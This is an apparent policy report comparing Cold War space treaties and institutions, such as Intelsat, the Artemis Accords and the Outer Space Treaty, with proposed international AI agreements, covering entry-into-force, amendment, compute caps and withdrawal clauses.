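Both rivals used Intelsat before they joined it. China bought American ground stations around the time of President Nixon's visit in 1972, over the objections of his defence secretary, who worried that they would improve Chinese military communications. China joined in 1977. The Soviet Union got an Intelsat ground station because the superpowers moved the hotline between Washington and Moscow onto satellites in 1978, with one link through Intelsat and another through a Soviet system. The Soviet Union joined in 1991, the year it dissolved.

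Intelsat took 13 years to bring in China and 27 to bring in the Soviet Union, and both joined after their relations with Washington had improved a great deal. The useful service probably made joining easy once the politics allowed it, but there is little sign that it improved the politics. Intelsat also required much less of its members than a treaty limiting conduct would, because it sold them a service and restricted them only lightly. Its 149 parties are therefore much better evidence of how to spread a service than of how to spread a ban.

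### The Artemis Accords and the rival lunar station

For its return to the Moon, the United States chose a looser form, the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies. NASA and the State Department led the drafting, and eight governments signed in October 2020. SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* (2026) lists ten principles, among them transparency, emergency assistance, registration of space objects and the avoidance of conflicts between missions. The Accords cover only governments' civil activities, not companies or the military. Most of the principles repeat duties from the space treaties. The one on resources is contentious because it states that extracting them does not in itself amount to claiming territory.

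By NASA's count, the Artemis Accords grew from 61 signatories in January 2026 to 77 on 19 October, when Uzbekistan signed (Shaw 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Vietnam became the 78th nine days later. Four countries signed in one week of September (Dooren 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*). Signing needs no vote in parliament and costs almost nothing, and it may lead to a role in NASA's Moon programme. In March, NASA invited all 61 signatories to the presentation of its Moon base plans, and more than forty came.

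China and Russia announced their own project, the International Lunar Research Station, in 2021. RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency, quotes the space corporation Roscosmos as saying that the project has 16 member countries, including Russia and China, plus two international organisations. A month later, *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026), a Xinhua article on Guangming Online, gave a total of 17 countries and organisations. The Chinese total may be one lower only because China left itself out.

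| | Artemis Accords | International Lunar Research Station |
|---|---|---|
| What a member joins | Published, non-binding principles | A construction project with unpublished principles |
| Countries in late 2026 | 78 | 16, by Russia's count |
| Launching states, out of 11 | 7: the United States, Japan, India, France, Israel, South Korea and New Zealand | 2: China and Russia |
| Members of both | Senegal, Serbia and Thailand | Senegal, Serbia and Thailand |

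The Artemis Accords have attracted far more launching states than the Moon Agreement. But China and Russia, whose lunar plans could most easily conflict with American ones, have not joined, though 17 more countries have signed since January. Iran and North Korea belong to neither agreement.

American law is part of the reason. In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from working with China bilaterally unless officials certify that no technology will leak. In October 2007 a Chinese vice minister had expressed interest in joining the International Space Station (Aerospace Corporation, 2025). China then built its own station, and on 25 November 2026 a Pakistani became the first foreign astronaut to board it. Signing the Accords would not lift the Wolf Amendment, so China would be accepting American principles without access to the American programme that makes signing attractive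 to others.

Russia had been a partner on the space station for more than twenty years and faced no such law, yet it declined to join in 2020. The head of its space agency, Dmitry Rogozin, called the plan too "US-centric", according to Universe Today's *NASA and Seven Countries Sign the Artemis Accords*. The complaint has some substance, because eight governments settled the text and everyone since has signed it unchanged. Intelsat's later members, by contrast, could count on a conference to reopen the terms.

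Chinese officials blame American pressure for the smaller size of their group. Wu Weiren, the chief designer of China's lunar programme, told Reuters that the United States was "always interfering" in its cooperation with other countries, including in Europe, according to Jalopnik's *U.S. Blocking Countries From Hitching Ride With Rival Moon Base Project*. The space news site Payload reports that American officials say they are not asking anybody to choose between the two groups. Both may be right, since Washington can welcome countries that join both groups while discouraging its allies from doing so.

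The three countries that belong to both all joined the Chinese–Russian project first and signed the Accords later. Thailand's science minister said the Accords would bring access to advanced technology and help the country compete in the space economy, according to the South China Morning Post. An analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, calls this "multi-alignment" and argues that most countries want several partners rather than a single bloc. It cites France and Brazil, which signed the Accords and kept working with China. In 2025, Chinese space officials also gave lunar samples to scientists in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, all Accords signatories.

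The overlap keeps the two groups from becoming closed camps, but it has not connected their rules. According to The Space Review, Pam Melroy, then NASA's deputy administrator, said she understood the two sets of principles to be similar, apart from the American commitments to open science and transparency. Outsiders cannot check this because the members of the Chinese–Russian project have not published their text. Thailand may have promised Beijing and Washington nearly the same thing, but that creates no obligations between the two.

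Each new signature has also come to count as a win for one side. Mike Gold, who helped to write the Accords at NASA, told SpacePolicyOnline that every member of the Chinese–Russian project that accepts them is "a special victory". The remark was generous towards Serbia, but it would give officials in Beijing who read it one more reason to see signing as a defeat.

### Weapons rules that stayed with one side

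Russia and China proposed their own space treaty in February 2008 to the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, and submitted a revised draft in June 2014. The treaty would ban all weapons from orbit, which Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not do, and forbid the use or threat of force against objects in space.

The United States rejected both versions, objecting that they contained no means of verification and would not stop a state from building ground-based missiles to shoot down satellites. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in January 2007, thirteen months before the first draft. The treaty would have banned the space-based missile defences that some Americans wanted, but not the kind of weapon that China had just tested. The Conference works by consensus and has not opened negotiations on the text.

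The American proposal has the same fault from the other side. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, and it asked others to do the same. A Russian test five months earlier had created more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. Nearly forty states have made the promise, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed it by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions.

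Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever destroyed a satellite in such a test. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained, so of the four states that most need to make the pledge, only the United States has. It could give up these tests easily because it had already shown that it could hit a satellite, first in 1985 and again in February 2008, eight days after Russia and China presented their draft. The pledge does not cover owning the missiles, or jamming or blinding satellites.

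It is still a good rule because debris endangers everyone's satellites, including Russian and Chinese ones, and more than 150 governments have now said so. But each side has offered to ban what its rival needs more than it does. France and China saw the 1963 test ban the same way.

A proposal can fail because of who sponsors it, even when both sides already accept the rule. In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, shortly after Washington had accused Russia of planning to break it. Russia vetoed the resolution and China abstained. A month later Russia proposed its own text, calling for all weapons to be kept out of space, which failed with seven votes for and seven against. Russia had been a party to the ban for 57 years, so it was objecting to the accusation that came with the American text and to that text's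 omission of other weapons.

### What let agreements cross the divide

Each of these texts was open to the rival, at least on paper, and most of the rivals stayed out.

| Text | Leading side | What a rival would gain by joining | What it would give up | Did the main rival join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | United States | Worldwide telephone and television links | Very little | China in 1977, the Soviet Union in 1991 |
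| Intersputnik | Soviet Union | A smaller network | Very little | No |
| Artemis Accords | United States | Little, while US law blocks cooperation | Some freedom to contest lunar mining | No |
| Draft treaty on weapons in space | Russia and China | Limits on American missile defence | The same option for itself | No |
| Pledge on anti-satellite tests | United States | Less debris, which it gets anyway | Further tests | No |

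Intelsat differed from the rest most clearly in offering satellites that a rival could use for ordinary purposes, could not easily match, and could try before accepting membership. The Accords offer China no comparable service, and China can reach the Moon without them.

Intelsat also changed its terms as it grew. Its 1964 agreement was more lopsided than the Accords, but it set a date for renegotiation, and countries that had joined by then took part. The Soviet Union did not join after the 1971 reform, so renegotiation alone was not enough to attract a rival. Renegotiation mattered more to countries between the two blocs, whose membership then made Intelsat the network everyone else had to connect to.

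China and the Soviet Union both joined Intelsat after relations had improved. This is the strongest objection to drawing design lessons from Intelsat, since better relations might have brought them into almost any useful body. But Intelsat's design still mattered. If it had admitted only American allies, or had refused to serve non-members, China would have had to negotiate its entry from scratch in the 1970s instead of joining a system it already used.

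Agreements hardened the divide between blocs when membership marked a state as being on one side, when the leading power's laws kept its rival from the benefits, or when the rule mainly restricted the rival's weapons. The first two conditions apply to the Artemis Accords, and the third applies to the proposals on space weapons.

### Three AI groupings

Governments have already begun to form groups around AI, and three of them show quite different ways to start.

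| | Council of Europe convention on AI | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | European democracies | United States | China |
| Form | Binding treaty, opened in September 2024 | Non-binding declaration, December 2025 | Organisation that China proposed in July 2025 |
| Subject | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Supply chains for chips, minerals and AI infrastructure | Cooperation on AI development and governance |
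| Who came in early | The EU, Britain and the United States, then Canada, Japan and others, all by signature | Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, then Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India | China invited all countries, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters |
| How the rival could enter | By invitation, if every party agrees | By agreement with the members | By accepting the invitation |

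**The Council of Europe convention** is the only treaty of the three. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated it with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel but not China. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, to enter into force. At the end of 2025 it had many signatures but no ratifications. The United States signed under President Biden but looks very unlikely to ratify under a president who opposes global rules on AI.

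The Council of Europe's AI convention requires governments to protect people's rights when public bodies use AI, but gives governments some choice over how to deal with private companies. It leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt national security, so it does little about the dangers that a US–China agreement would address. It could still spread widely among democracies, as other Council of Europe treaties have. A state that took no part in the negotiations can join only after the treaty enters into force and only if all the parties consent, so any one party could keep China out. That matters little at present because China has shown no interest in a treaty built on democracy and the rule of law.

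Pax Silica is closer to the Secure Chips Agreement, though it contains no duties that a court or inspector could enforce. Its members promise to work together on secure supplies of everything from minerals to data centres, and its American organisers want to reduce dependence on China. At the launch, the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, took part but did not sign. Taiwan, which is also vital to chipmaking, did not sign either and contributed only as a guest.

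Pax Silica was thus weaker at the start than its list of rich members suggested. It later added the United Arab Emirates and India. Both have large ambitions in AI and reasons to avoid depending entirely on Washington, so they resemble Thailand and Serbia more than Japan.

A binding chips agreement would make that position much harder to hold. Thailand can belong to both lunar groups because neither forbids anything the other requires. The Secure Chips Agreement would be exclusive by design, and a member that shared its data centres with Chinese companies would probably break it. States would have to choose, and Europe's decision to develop its own rocket after the launch restrictions on Symphonie suggests that some of them would build their own alternatives.

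Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the **World AI Cooperation Organization** at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi Jinping asked Asian and Pacific leaders to support it that November. China has presented it as a way for developing countries to share in the technology. Like Intersputnik, it comes from the power with fewer allies and appeals to countries that feel left out of American arrangements. But China can offer much more in AI than the Soviet Union could in satellites, including capable models that anyone may download and run.

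American membership is hard to imagine under Trump. Without the United States, a body with many members would give countries a forum and some training, and it might set technical standards that Chinese companies already meet. But it would not limit or monitor the American developers whose models are among the most capable in the world. China also prefers the UN as the main channel, so it is unclear how much authority Beijing wants the new body to have.

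None of the three offers its main rival what Intelsat offered China, a service it wanted and could use before joining. A bloc could begin with safety. The United States and its partners could set up a shared centre that tests models and sends out warnings about dangerous ones. They could let Chinese developers submit models on the same terms as their own companies, and every member country could accept a good result as evidence that a model is fit for sale there. Chinese companies that sell abroad would have a commercial reason to take part, as telephone companies had with satellites, and the centre would learn about models that people in member countries already use.

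This would work only if the tests did not require a company to hand over its model or training methods to a foreign government. Chinese regulators might also forbid their companies from taking part, and Congress might object to helping them. Even then, the centre would still be useful to its other members, whereas a limit on training accomplishes little unless the rival accepts it.

Voting shares would be harder to agree on than they were in 1964. Comsat accepted shares based on use because the United States was by far the largest user, and the Soviet Union disliked them because it would have been a small user. China uses a great deal of AI, so votes in proportion to use would give it substantial influence. Beijing would therefore find such a rule more attractive than Moscow found Intelsat's, and Washington would find it much less attractive than it did in 1964. The American founders might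 insist on a ceiling on latecomers' shares, like Intelsat's 17 percent. China would almost certainly refuse to join under one, so the ceiling would have to expire before China was ready to join.

Countries that belong to groups on both sides could help in the meantime if the groups used the same wording for one narrow duty, such as what governments must report about a serious AI incident and how soon. India or the United Arab Emirates could then send one report to both groups, and the warning would reach Washington and Beijing without either having to sign the other's text. Thailand and Serbia cannot do this on the Moon because China and Russia keep their principles private, so the AI wording would have to be public from the start.

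## Writing the clauses on joining, changing and leaving

Intelsat's founders put a date for renegotiation into their first agreement. The space treaties cover such matters in their last few articles, the final clauses, which set how many ratifications bring a treaty into force, how the parties can change the text, and how a party can leave. COPUOS reused much of the wording from one treaty to the next, so the texts published by the United Nations are easy to compare.

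| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Must the founding powers be among them? | Depositary | Amendment | Review | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 5 | Yes: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | Those three governments | A majority of parties must accept; binds only those that do | None | One year's notice |
| Rescue Agreement | 5 | Yes, the same three | The same three | Same | None | One year's notice |
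| Liability Convention | 5 | No | The same three | Same | On the General Assembly's agenda after ten years; a conference possible after five | One year's notice |
| Registration Convention | 5 | No | UN Secretary-General | Same | Same, with attention to new technology | One year's notice |
| Moon Agreement | 5 | No | UN Secretary-General | Same | Same, and a conference must also consider the mining regime | One year's notice |

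Any state may join any of the five space treaties without the existing parties' consent. Once a treaty has been in force for a year, a party may leave it without giving a reason.

### Who must ratify before a treaty takes effect

Bulgaria deposited its ratification of the Outer Space Treaty in London on 19 April 1967 and Czechoslovakia did so on 11 May, according to the UK government. Neither was bound until 10 October, when the three depositary powers completed their own ratifications. Requiring those three ratifications before the treaty took effect protected smaller states from accepting limits that the space powers might never accept. It also meant that neither superpower had to go first, since its ratification had no effect until the other ratified too.

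The Moon Agreement had no such rule. It entered into force in 1984 with five parties, none of them a leading space power. Under the Outer Space Treaty's clause, it would still not be in force, because none of the three powers has ratified it.

Two successful treaties had the same clause, so it does not by itself explain the agreement's failure. The Liability Convention, which covers compensation for damage from falling spacecraft, took effect on 1 September 1972, once Bulgaria, Mali, Ireland, Ecuador and Niger had joined. It bound no launching state for the next thirteen months, and the Dutch Treaty Database lists 19 parties that joined before any launching state did. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then all ratified on 9 October 1973. The Registration Convention entered into force in September 1976 with the United States as its fifth party, and the Soviet Union joined 16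 months later.

The clause therefore mattered less than whether the founding powers wanted the treaty. But the clause does affect who controls a treaty that those powers don't join. Six of the Moon Agreement's 17 parties could request a review conference and nine could approve one, which would have to consider the mining regime. A launching state that joined now would be only one of 18 parties.

The conditions for an AI agreement to take effect should depend on what the parties are giving up. A duty to report incidents would need ratification only by the United States and China, and other states could join afterwards. A limit on training should also require both countries to ratify, because neither would stop while the other was free to continue. A threshold based on size would be less reliable, such as the one in the Paris Agreement on climate change, which required 55 parties that together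 produced at least 55 percent of the world's emissions. American companies own most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a similar threshold based on computing power could bring a limit into force without China.

Naming more countries would give each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states that must all ratify, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Negotiators could name only the two founders and require a handful of ratifications from any other states that host large data centres, so that no single host could hold up the agreement.

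### Which governments may join

The words "open to all States" did not settle who could join, because in the 1960s governments disagreed about which states existed. Having three depositaries avoided this problem. East Germany, which Washington and London did not recognise, could join the Outer Space Treaty through Moscow. In 1972 Britain put on record that an unrecognised government would not gain recognition by signing the Liability Convention or depositing an instrument.

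Who can join an AI agreement would matter because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. When China joined the Liability Convention in 1988, it declared Taiwan's earlier ratification illegal and void. A treaty deposited with the UN would probably exclude Taiwan, since the General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing in 1971. Making the United States and China joint depositaries would not solve this, because Beijing would object to any instrument Washington accepted from Taipei. The World Trade Organization offers a better model. Taiwan joined it in January 2002 as a "separate customs territory", three weeks after China did. An AI agreement could admit territories that control their own chip exports without calling them states.

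None of the five space treaties restricts reservations, the statements a state makes on joining to limit what it accepts. Turkey declared that it would apply the Liability and Registration Conventions only to parties with which it had diplomatic relations. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Cyprus objected partly because the declaration left it unclear which parties Turkey had obligations to. In an incident-reporting agreement, such a declaration could let a state withhold a warning from a neighbour that needed it, so the agreement should forbid reservations to the duty to warn.

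### The Outer Space Treaty since 1967

No state has left the Outer Space Treaty, and the parties have never amended it. Its membership is still growing, from 110 at the start of 2020, by UNOOSA's count, to 118 by the end of 2025. But governments have tested the text in several ways.

National laws on space mining have tested the Outer Space Treaty. In November 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies. Luxembourg followed in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Critics argue that a state which grants such rights is in effect appropriating part of space, which Article II forbids. The governments reply that owning extracted minerals is no more a claim to the Moon than owning caught fish is a claim to the ocean, and the Artemis Accords take the same position. The treaty doesn't mention extracted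 resources, so both readings are possible. No company has yet mined anything in space, and no state has left the treaty over the dispute.

A more serious test came in 2024, when the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. As with FOBS, the treaty clearly forbids placing such a weapon in orbit but does not clearly forbid building one. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban, which thirteen of the fifteen members supported. It could have withdrawn from the treaty with a year's notice and then put such a weapon in orbit without breaking it. Instead it denied the charge and remained a party. Russia apparently still values being able to say that it complies, though this gives no assurance about what it is building.

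COPUOS has found it harder to add to the rules. Martinez reports that the committee, now with 110 members, could not agree on a report of its June 2026 session, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027. Delegations argued over whether documents should say "developing countries", a term the United States had rejected in February. An expert group on sharing data about objects in orbit could not agree on its recommendations either. A UN cash shortage had also cut the session by a day.

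Governments disagree about what to do next. At the April 2026 session of the committee's Legal Subcommittee, Greece suggested that the working group on space resources learn from the International Seabed Authority and the rules for Antarctica, according to United Nations transcripts. The United States opposes further binding agreements on the fundamentals and prefers non-binding principles and guidance. It also warned that unless companies could contribute more, the committee "risks being left behind".

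In the Harvard Gazette's *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue. But big hurdles loom*, Ely Sandler, a research fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes that the Outer Space Treaty's parties meet every year, as climate negotiators do, to agree on what the treaty's vague terms mean. Article IX, for example, requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests but does not define the phrase. Sandler says the results would become international law. That is probably too strong, because a conference can settle how to read an existing duty but usually can't create a new one unless the treaty gives it that power. He puts the chance of such a conference within a year at "vanishingly slim".

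In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) call the treaty a weak legal instrument with no real means of enforcement or of settling disputes permanently. Both are astronomers who want states to recognise space as an environment in law, but they still consider the treaty the best option available.

The treaty has lasted largely because it is vague. It contains no technical limits that could go out of date, and its general terms have let governments with opposite views on mining remain parties. Sandler thinks the same vagueness has left it almost without binding force. A limit on AI training could not last in this way, because it would need a number that would soon be wrong.

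### Changing a limit without ratifying again

Amendments to any of the five space treaties take effect once a majority of parties accept them, and bind only the parties that accept. An amendment to the Outer Space Treaty would now need 60 acceptances, each given through that government's own constitutional procedure. The founding powers have no veto but do not need one, since no amendment can bind them without their consent. Under the 1963 test ban treaty, by contrast, an amendment binds every party once a majority ratify it, but that majority must include all three original powers.

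Neither procedure would work for a technical threshold. The founding powers took 18 months to ratify the Liability Convention after it opened for signature. Scher and colleagues assume that computing needs fall threefold each year. At that rate, a new AI limit that took 18 months to ratify would be about five times too loose when it took effect. Under the space treaties' rule, the parties would also have different limits, depending on whether they had ratified the change.

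The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster method. Its parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a decision at one of their meetings. If they can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change binds every party six months after the depositary notifies them, with no new ratification. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which countries must ratify. The United States took until 2022 to ratify the 2016 amendment that added a family of refrigerants.

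An AI agreement could divide its text in a similar way:

1. The main articles would state the duty, such as not training a model above the limit, and the level of capability that the limit is meant to prevent.
2. An annex would contain the number.
3. A technical body would report every six months on how much computation that level of capability now requires.
4. The parties would vote on a new number, with both founding powers in the majority.
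5. The new number would bind everyone after a short delay, perhaps 60 days.

National legislatures would want to know how far the number could change without their approval. The treaty could set a maximum change, such as a factor of three a year, and require an ordinary amendment for anything larger. A senator could then work out the strictest limit that might result from voting for the treaty. Governments would also need domestic laws to put each new number into effect. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that American courts could not enforce some later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties as law.

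This method could keep a limit up to date for only a few years. If the parties started at 10^24 operations, the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, and cut it to a third each year, the limit would be about 4 × 10^21 after five years. Sixteen H100 chips, which their draft leaves unmonitored, could perform that many operations in about three days. By then the parties would need to monitor much smaller clusters or rely on something other than computation.

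### A fixed term and conditions for raising the limit

Most proposals to limit AI training treat the limit as temporary, but few specify how it would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the exit terms of earlier agreements, including the ABM Treaty on missile defences, the START arms treaty and the Paris Agreement. None lists conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early.

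Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training compute, and that a few states outside the agreement could become competitors. Finke calls anything that triggers a higher cap a "relaxation condition", and judges each candidate by how well it tracks the real risk, how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used it, in that order of importance.

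| What would trigger a higher cap | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Nobody can dispute it | Developers can prepare for the date whether or not the risk has fallen |
| A council of experts judges the risk low enough | Follows the actual risk most closely | Governments may weigh the risks differently from the council |
| No serious AI incidents for a set period | Easy to check | Someone could stage an incident, and a quiet period under limits says little about what would happen without them |
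| A single, internationally monitored AI project exists | Reduces the pressure to race | A state whose participation is essential could keep the cap in place by staying out |
| Conditions that the parties write later | Leaves time for research | The parties may never agree on them |

Finke recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not agreed on conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

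The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed states to research on the ozone layer and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses the order, because AI develops too fast for governments to study it first and restrict it afterwards. The restrictions would apply from the first day, and only the conditions for easing them would be set later.

The Moon Agreement also left important terms to a later conference, but it put no limit on what the states able to mine might have to give up there. Under Finke's plan, a government would know it was giving up large training runs for five years and that nobody could extend the cap without its agreement.

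That second assurance is also the plan's weakness, because an extension needs agreement. A government that wanted to be free of the cap could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to pass. The leading country might find this attractive, especially if it used the time to build data centres. To prevent this, the treaty could keep the cap in place unless a majority including both founders voted to end it. But governments would be less willing to sign, because either founder could then keep the cap in place indefinitely.

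The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed time or forever. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The states without nuclear weapons used the decision to obtain commitments from the nuclear powers, including a promise to finish negotiating a full test ban by 1996. The fixed term agreed in 1968 gave them this influence, and they lost much of it once the treaty became permanent.

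Something similar in an AI agreement could help countries outside the founding group. A vote every five years that included them would give the founding powers a regular reason to keep their promises on access and shared profits. The number itself would need updating more often, though. If efficiency tripled each year, developers at the end of the five years could do with one operation what took 243 at the start.

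### How much notice a state should give before leaving

Finke would let a party leave for extraordinary reasons with four months' notice. The period is meant to let a party withdraw in time to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the quickest anyone has built a frontier facility is about four, and Finke chose the shorter time. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements that other researchers had analysed, so most of them require longer notice.

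The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice of withdrawal. The best notice period for an AI agreement depends on who moves first. Suppose that a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs about four months, a third of that year, for a training run of 10^27 operations, fifty times the estimate for GPT-4. Suppose too that a government takes a month to react, and that states may build data centres during the notice period.

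| What happens | How far behind the responding state finishes, with four months' notice | With one year's notice |
|---|---|---|
| A party leaves, and a rival that already has the data centres follows | 1 month | 1 month |
| A party leaves, and a rival that needs a year to build one follows | 9 months | 1 month |
| An outsider builds a data centre in four months, and a party that already has one leaves to respond | 1 month | 9 months |

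For two countries with large data centres, such as the United States and China, the length of the notice period doesn't affect which of them wins, because the second can file its own notice soon after the first. A longer period would still give them more time to talk. The length matters much more to the other parties. A one-year period protects a state that would have to build data centres before it could respond to a withdrawal, while a four-month period protects the parties from an outsider, which is the only case Finke's calculation covers.

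It also depends on a high cap, roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower cap, which an outsider could pass in 12 days with 1,000 chips in an ordinary building. Finke's method would therefore give that draft almost no notice period.

Negotiators could give parties two ways to leave the treaty. A party could leave for any reason with a year's notice, as in the space treaties. It could leave in four months if it showed inspectors that an outsider was building an unrestricted data centre. Before anyone left, the parties should be able to raise the cap together within weeks, so that nobody had to leave to keep up. The four-month route would still be necessary because one founding power might block the increase for its own advantage.

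Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, because states have used such clauses in ways that others disputed. The Outer Space Treaty gives some reason to keep one. Its clause is among the easiest to use because it requires no explanation, yet no state has used it in nearly sixty years. Only Saudi Arabia has used the identical clause in the Moon Agreement. A state is also more likely to accept a strict limit if it knows that it can leave, and without a clause it might stop complying.

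North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and suspended the decision one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and said that only one day remained. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal. An AI agreement should therefore require a state that suspends or cancels its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

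Russia avoided New START's notice period for withdrawal by suspending its participation, a step for which the treaty had no procedure. An AI agreement could treat any refusal of inspections as notice of withdrawal, so that the notice period would begin for the other members. Inspections should continue until that period ends. In a chips agreement, the departing state should also have to return the chips it received as a member or keep them under inspection. Otherwise a government could join, get the chips it needed and leave with them a year later.

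## How far the space record applies to frontier AI

The best-known case for using the Outer Space Treaty as a model for AI comes from Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, who now directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge. In *Lessons from history* (2020), she pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the treaty in the middle of the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the Moon. If they could agree then, she argued, governments have no reason to think agreement on AI is impossible now.

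Harding considers the treaty's narrow scope a strength. Its drafters settled what governments could agree on and left the rest, so the world had a basic political framework by the time of the Moon landing. Quartz, reporting on her argument, added that the treaty is worded more firmly than most AI principles. It forbids military bases on the Moon, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, says only that AI should benefit people and the planet.

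Verity Harding prefers the space example to the atomic bomb, a comparison she rejects in her 2024 book, according to Princeton University Press's page on *AI Needs You*. In the BCG Henderson Institute interview *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she warns that people who call AI an arms race are "making it true by using the analogy". The warning is reasonable, but space and nuclear diplomacy were more closely linked than she suggests. The Outer Space Treaty was partly an arms control agreement, and Johnson administration officials read its weapons article leniently, in part to protect the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

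In his review *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025), a law professor in Singapore, calls Harding's historical examples "curious" because private interests now drive space exploration. He also disputes her description of space and AI as blank sheets for global rules. He is clearly right about space, because the General Assembly had adopted three resolutions on it before treaty talks began, and both powers copied from them.

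### Can a Cold War treaty teach anything about AI?

Other critics object to using Cold War technology treaties as models for AI at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI and collects the usual objections. Nuclear weapons are a single kind of weapon, while AI has uses across the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies do most of the research, progress is fast and uncertain, and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of the bomb. Most of these objections also apply to using the space treaties as models.

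Hatz replies that the nuclear comparison can be useful even if the technologies are very different. Scholars borrow concepts such as deterrence from the nuclear age, learn which approaches to avoid, and cite bold old proposals as proof that governments once took such ideas seriously. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it expected the plan to preserve American dominance. A rival would probably also reject an AI treaty that preserved American dominance.

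This defence works better for failures than for successes. A past failure can give negotiators reason to avoid a clause even if only one of the failure's causes is still present. The Moon Agreement is a useful warning because powerful states still dislike open-ended commitments. Repeating a success, as Harding asks negotiators to do, requires most of the conditions that produced it.

### Five differences that weaken the lessons

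**Companies build the leading models.** In 1966 the two governments ran the programmes that the treaty would restrict, so each could order its own agencies to comply. *Space Citizen*, a paper on space governance, describes today's space institutions as products of a time when states were the main actors. In AI, Chesterman cites a Stanford count of dozens of significant models released in 2022, all but three of them by industry. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, whereas no rocket maker had a comparable role in 1966. Experts assess the proposed slowdown in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

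Companies develop frontier AI, which weakens the lesson that two governments can agree on a text and then carry it out. The governments would need domestic laws that bind their companies, and the companies could lobby against those laws, as aerospace firms did against the Moon Agreement. Intelsat, which a private company led, is a closer precedent. AI developers could sign a technical agreement on incident reports and testing alongside a treaty between governments, much as telephone companies signed Intelsat's commercial agreement.

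**AI already makes money.** Companies sell frontier models across the economy, whereas neither superpower had much use for bombs in orbit in 1967, and mining the Moon was a distant prospect in 1979. In Quartz, Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation makes this objection to Harding's comparison. This difference weakens the lesson that rivals can ban something before anyone depends on it. But nobody has yet built superintelligence in the narrow sense, so for that technology alone, negotiators are still in a position similar to that of 1967.

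Immediate profits from AI make it both easier and harder to agree on sharing future gains. Negotiators can base a sharing formula on companies' actual accounts, which nobody could do for lunar minerals. But the companies can also calculate what they would owe, and they have more reason to resist than the mining firms of 1980 had.

**Anyone can copy a released model.** A state that wants to reach orbit has to build rockets or pay someone who has them. But if an AI company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with suitable chips can run or alter a copy, and the company cannot recall the weights.

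Scher and colleagues counted two openly released models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, among those near the frontier in 2025. A state that stayed outside an agreement could therefore use a free model not far behind the best. This makes access to models with private weights a weaker reason to join than access to Intelsat's satellites was, since nobody gave away satellite links. Open release also makes the Liability Convention a weaker precedent. The convention holds a launching state liable for each object, but a developer's government may know nothing about what a stranger has done with a downloaded copy of a model. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive rules.

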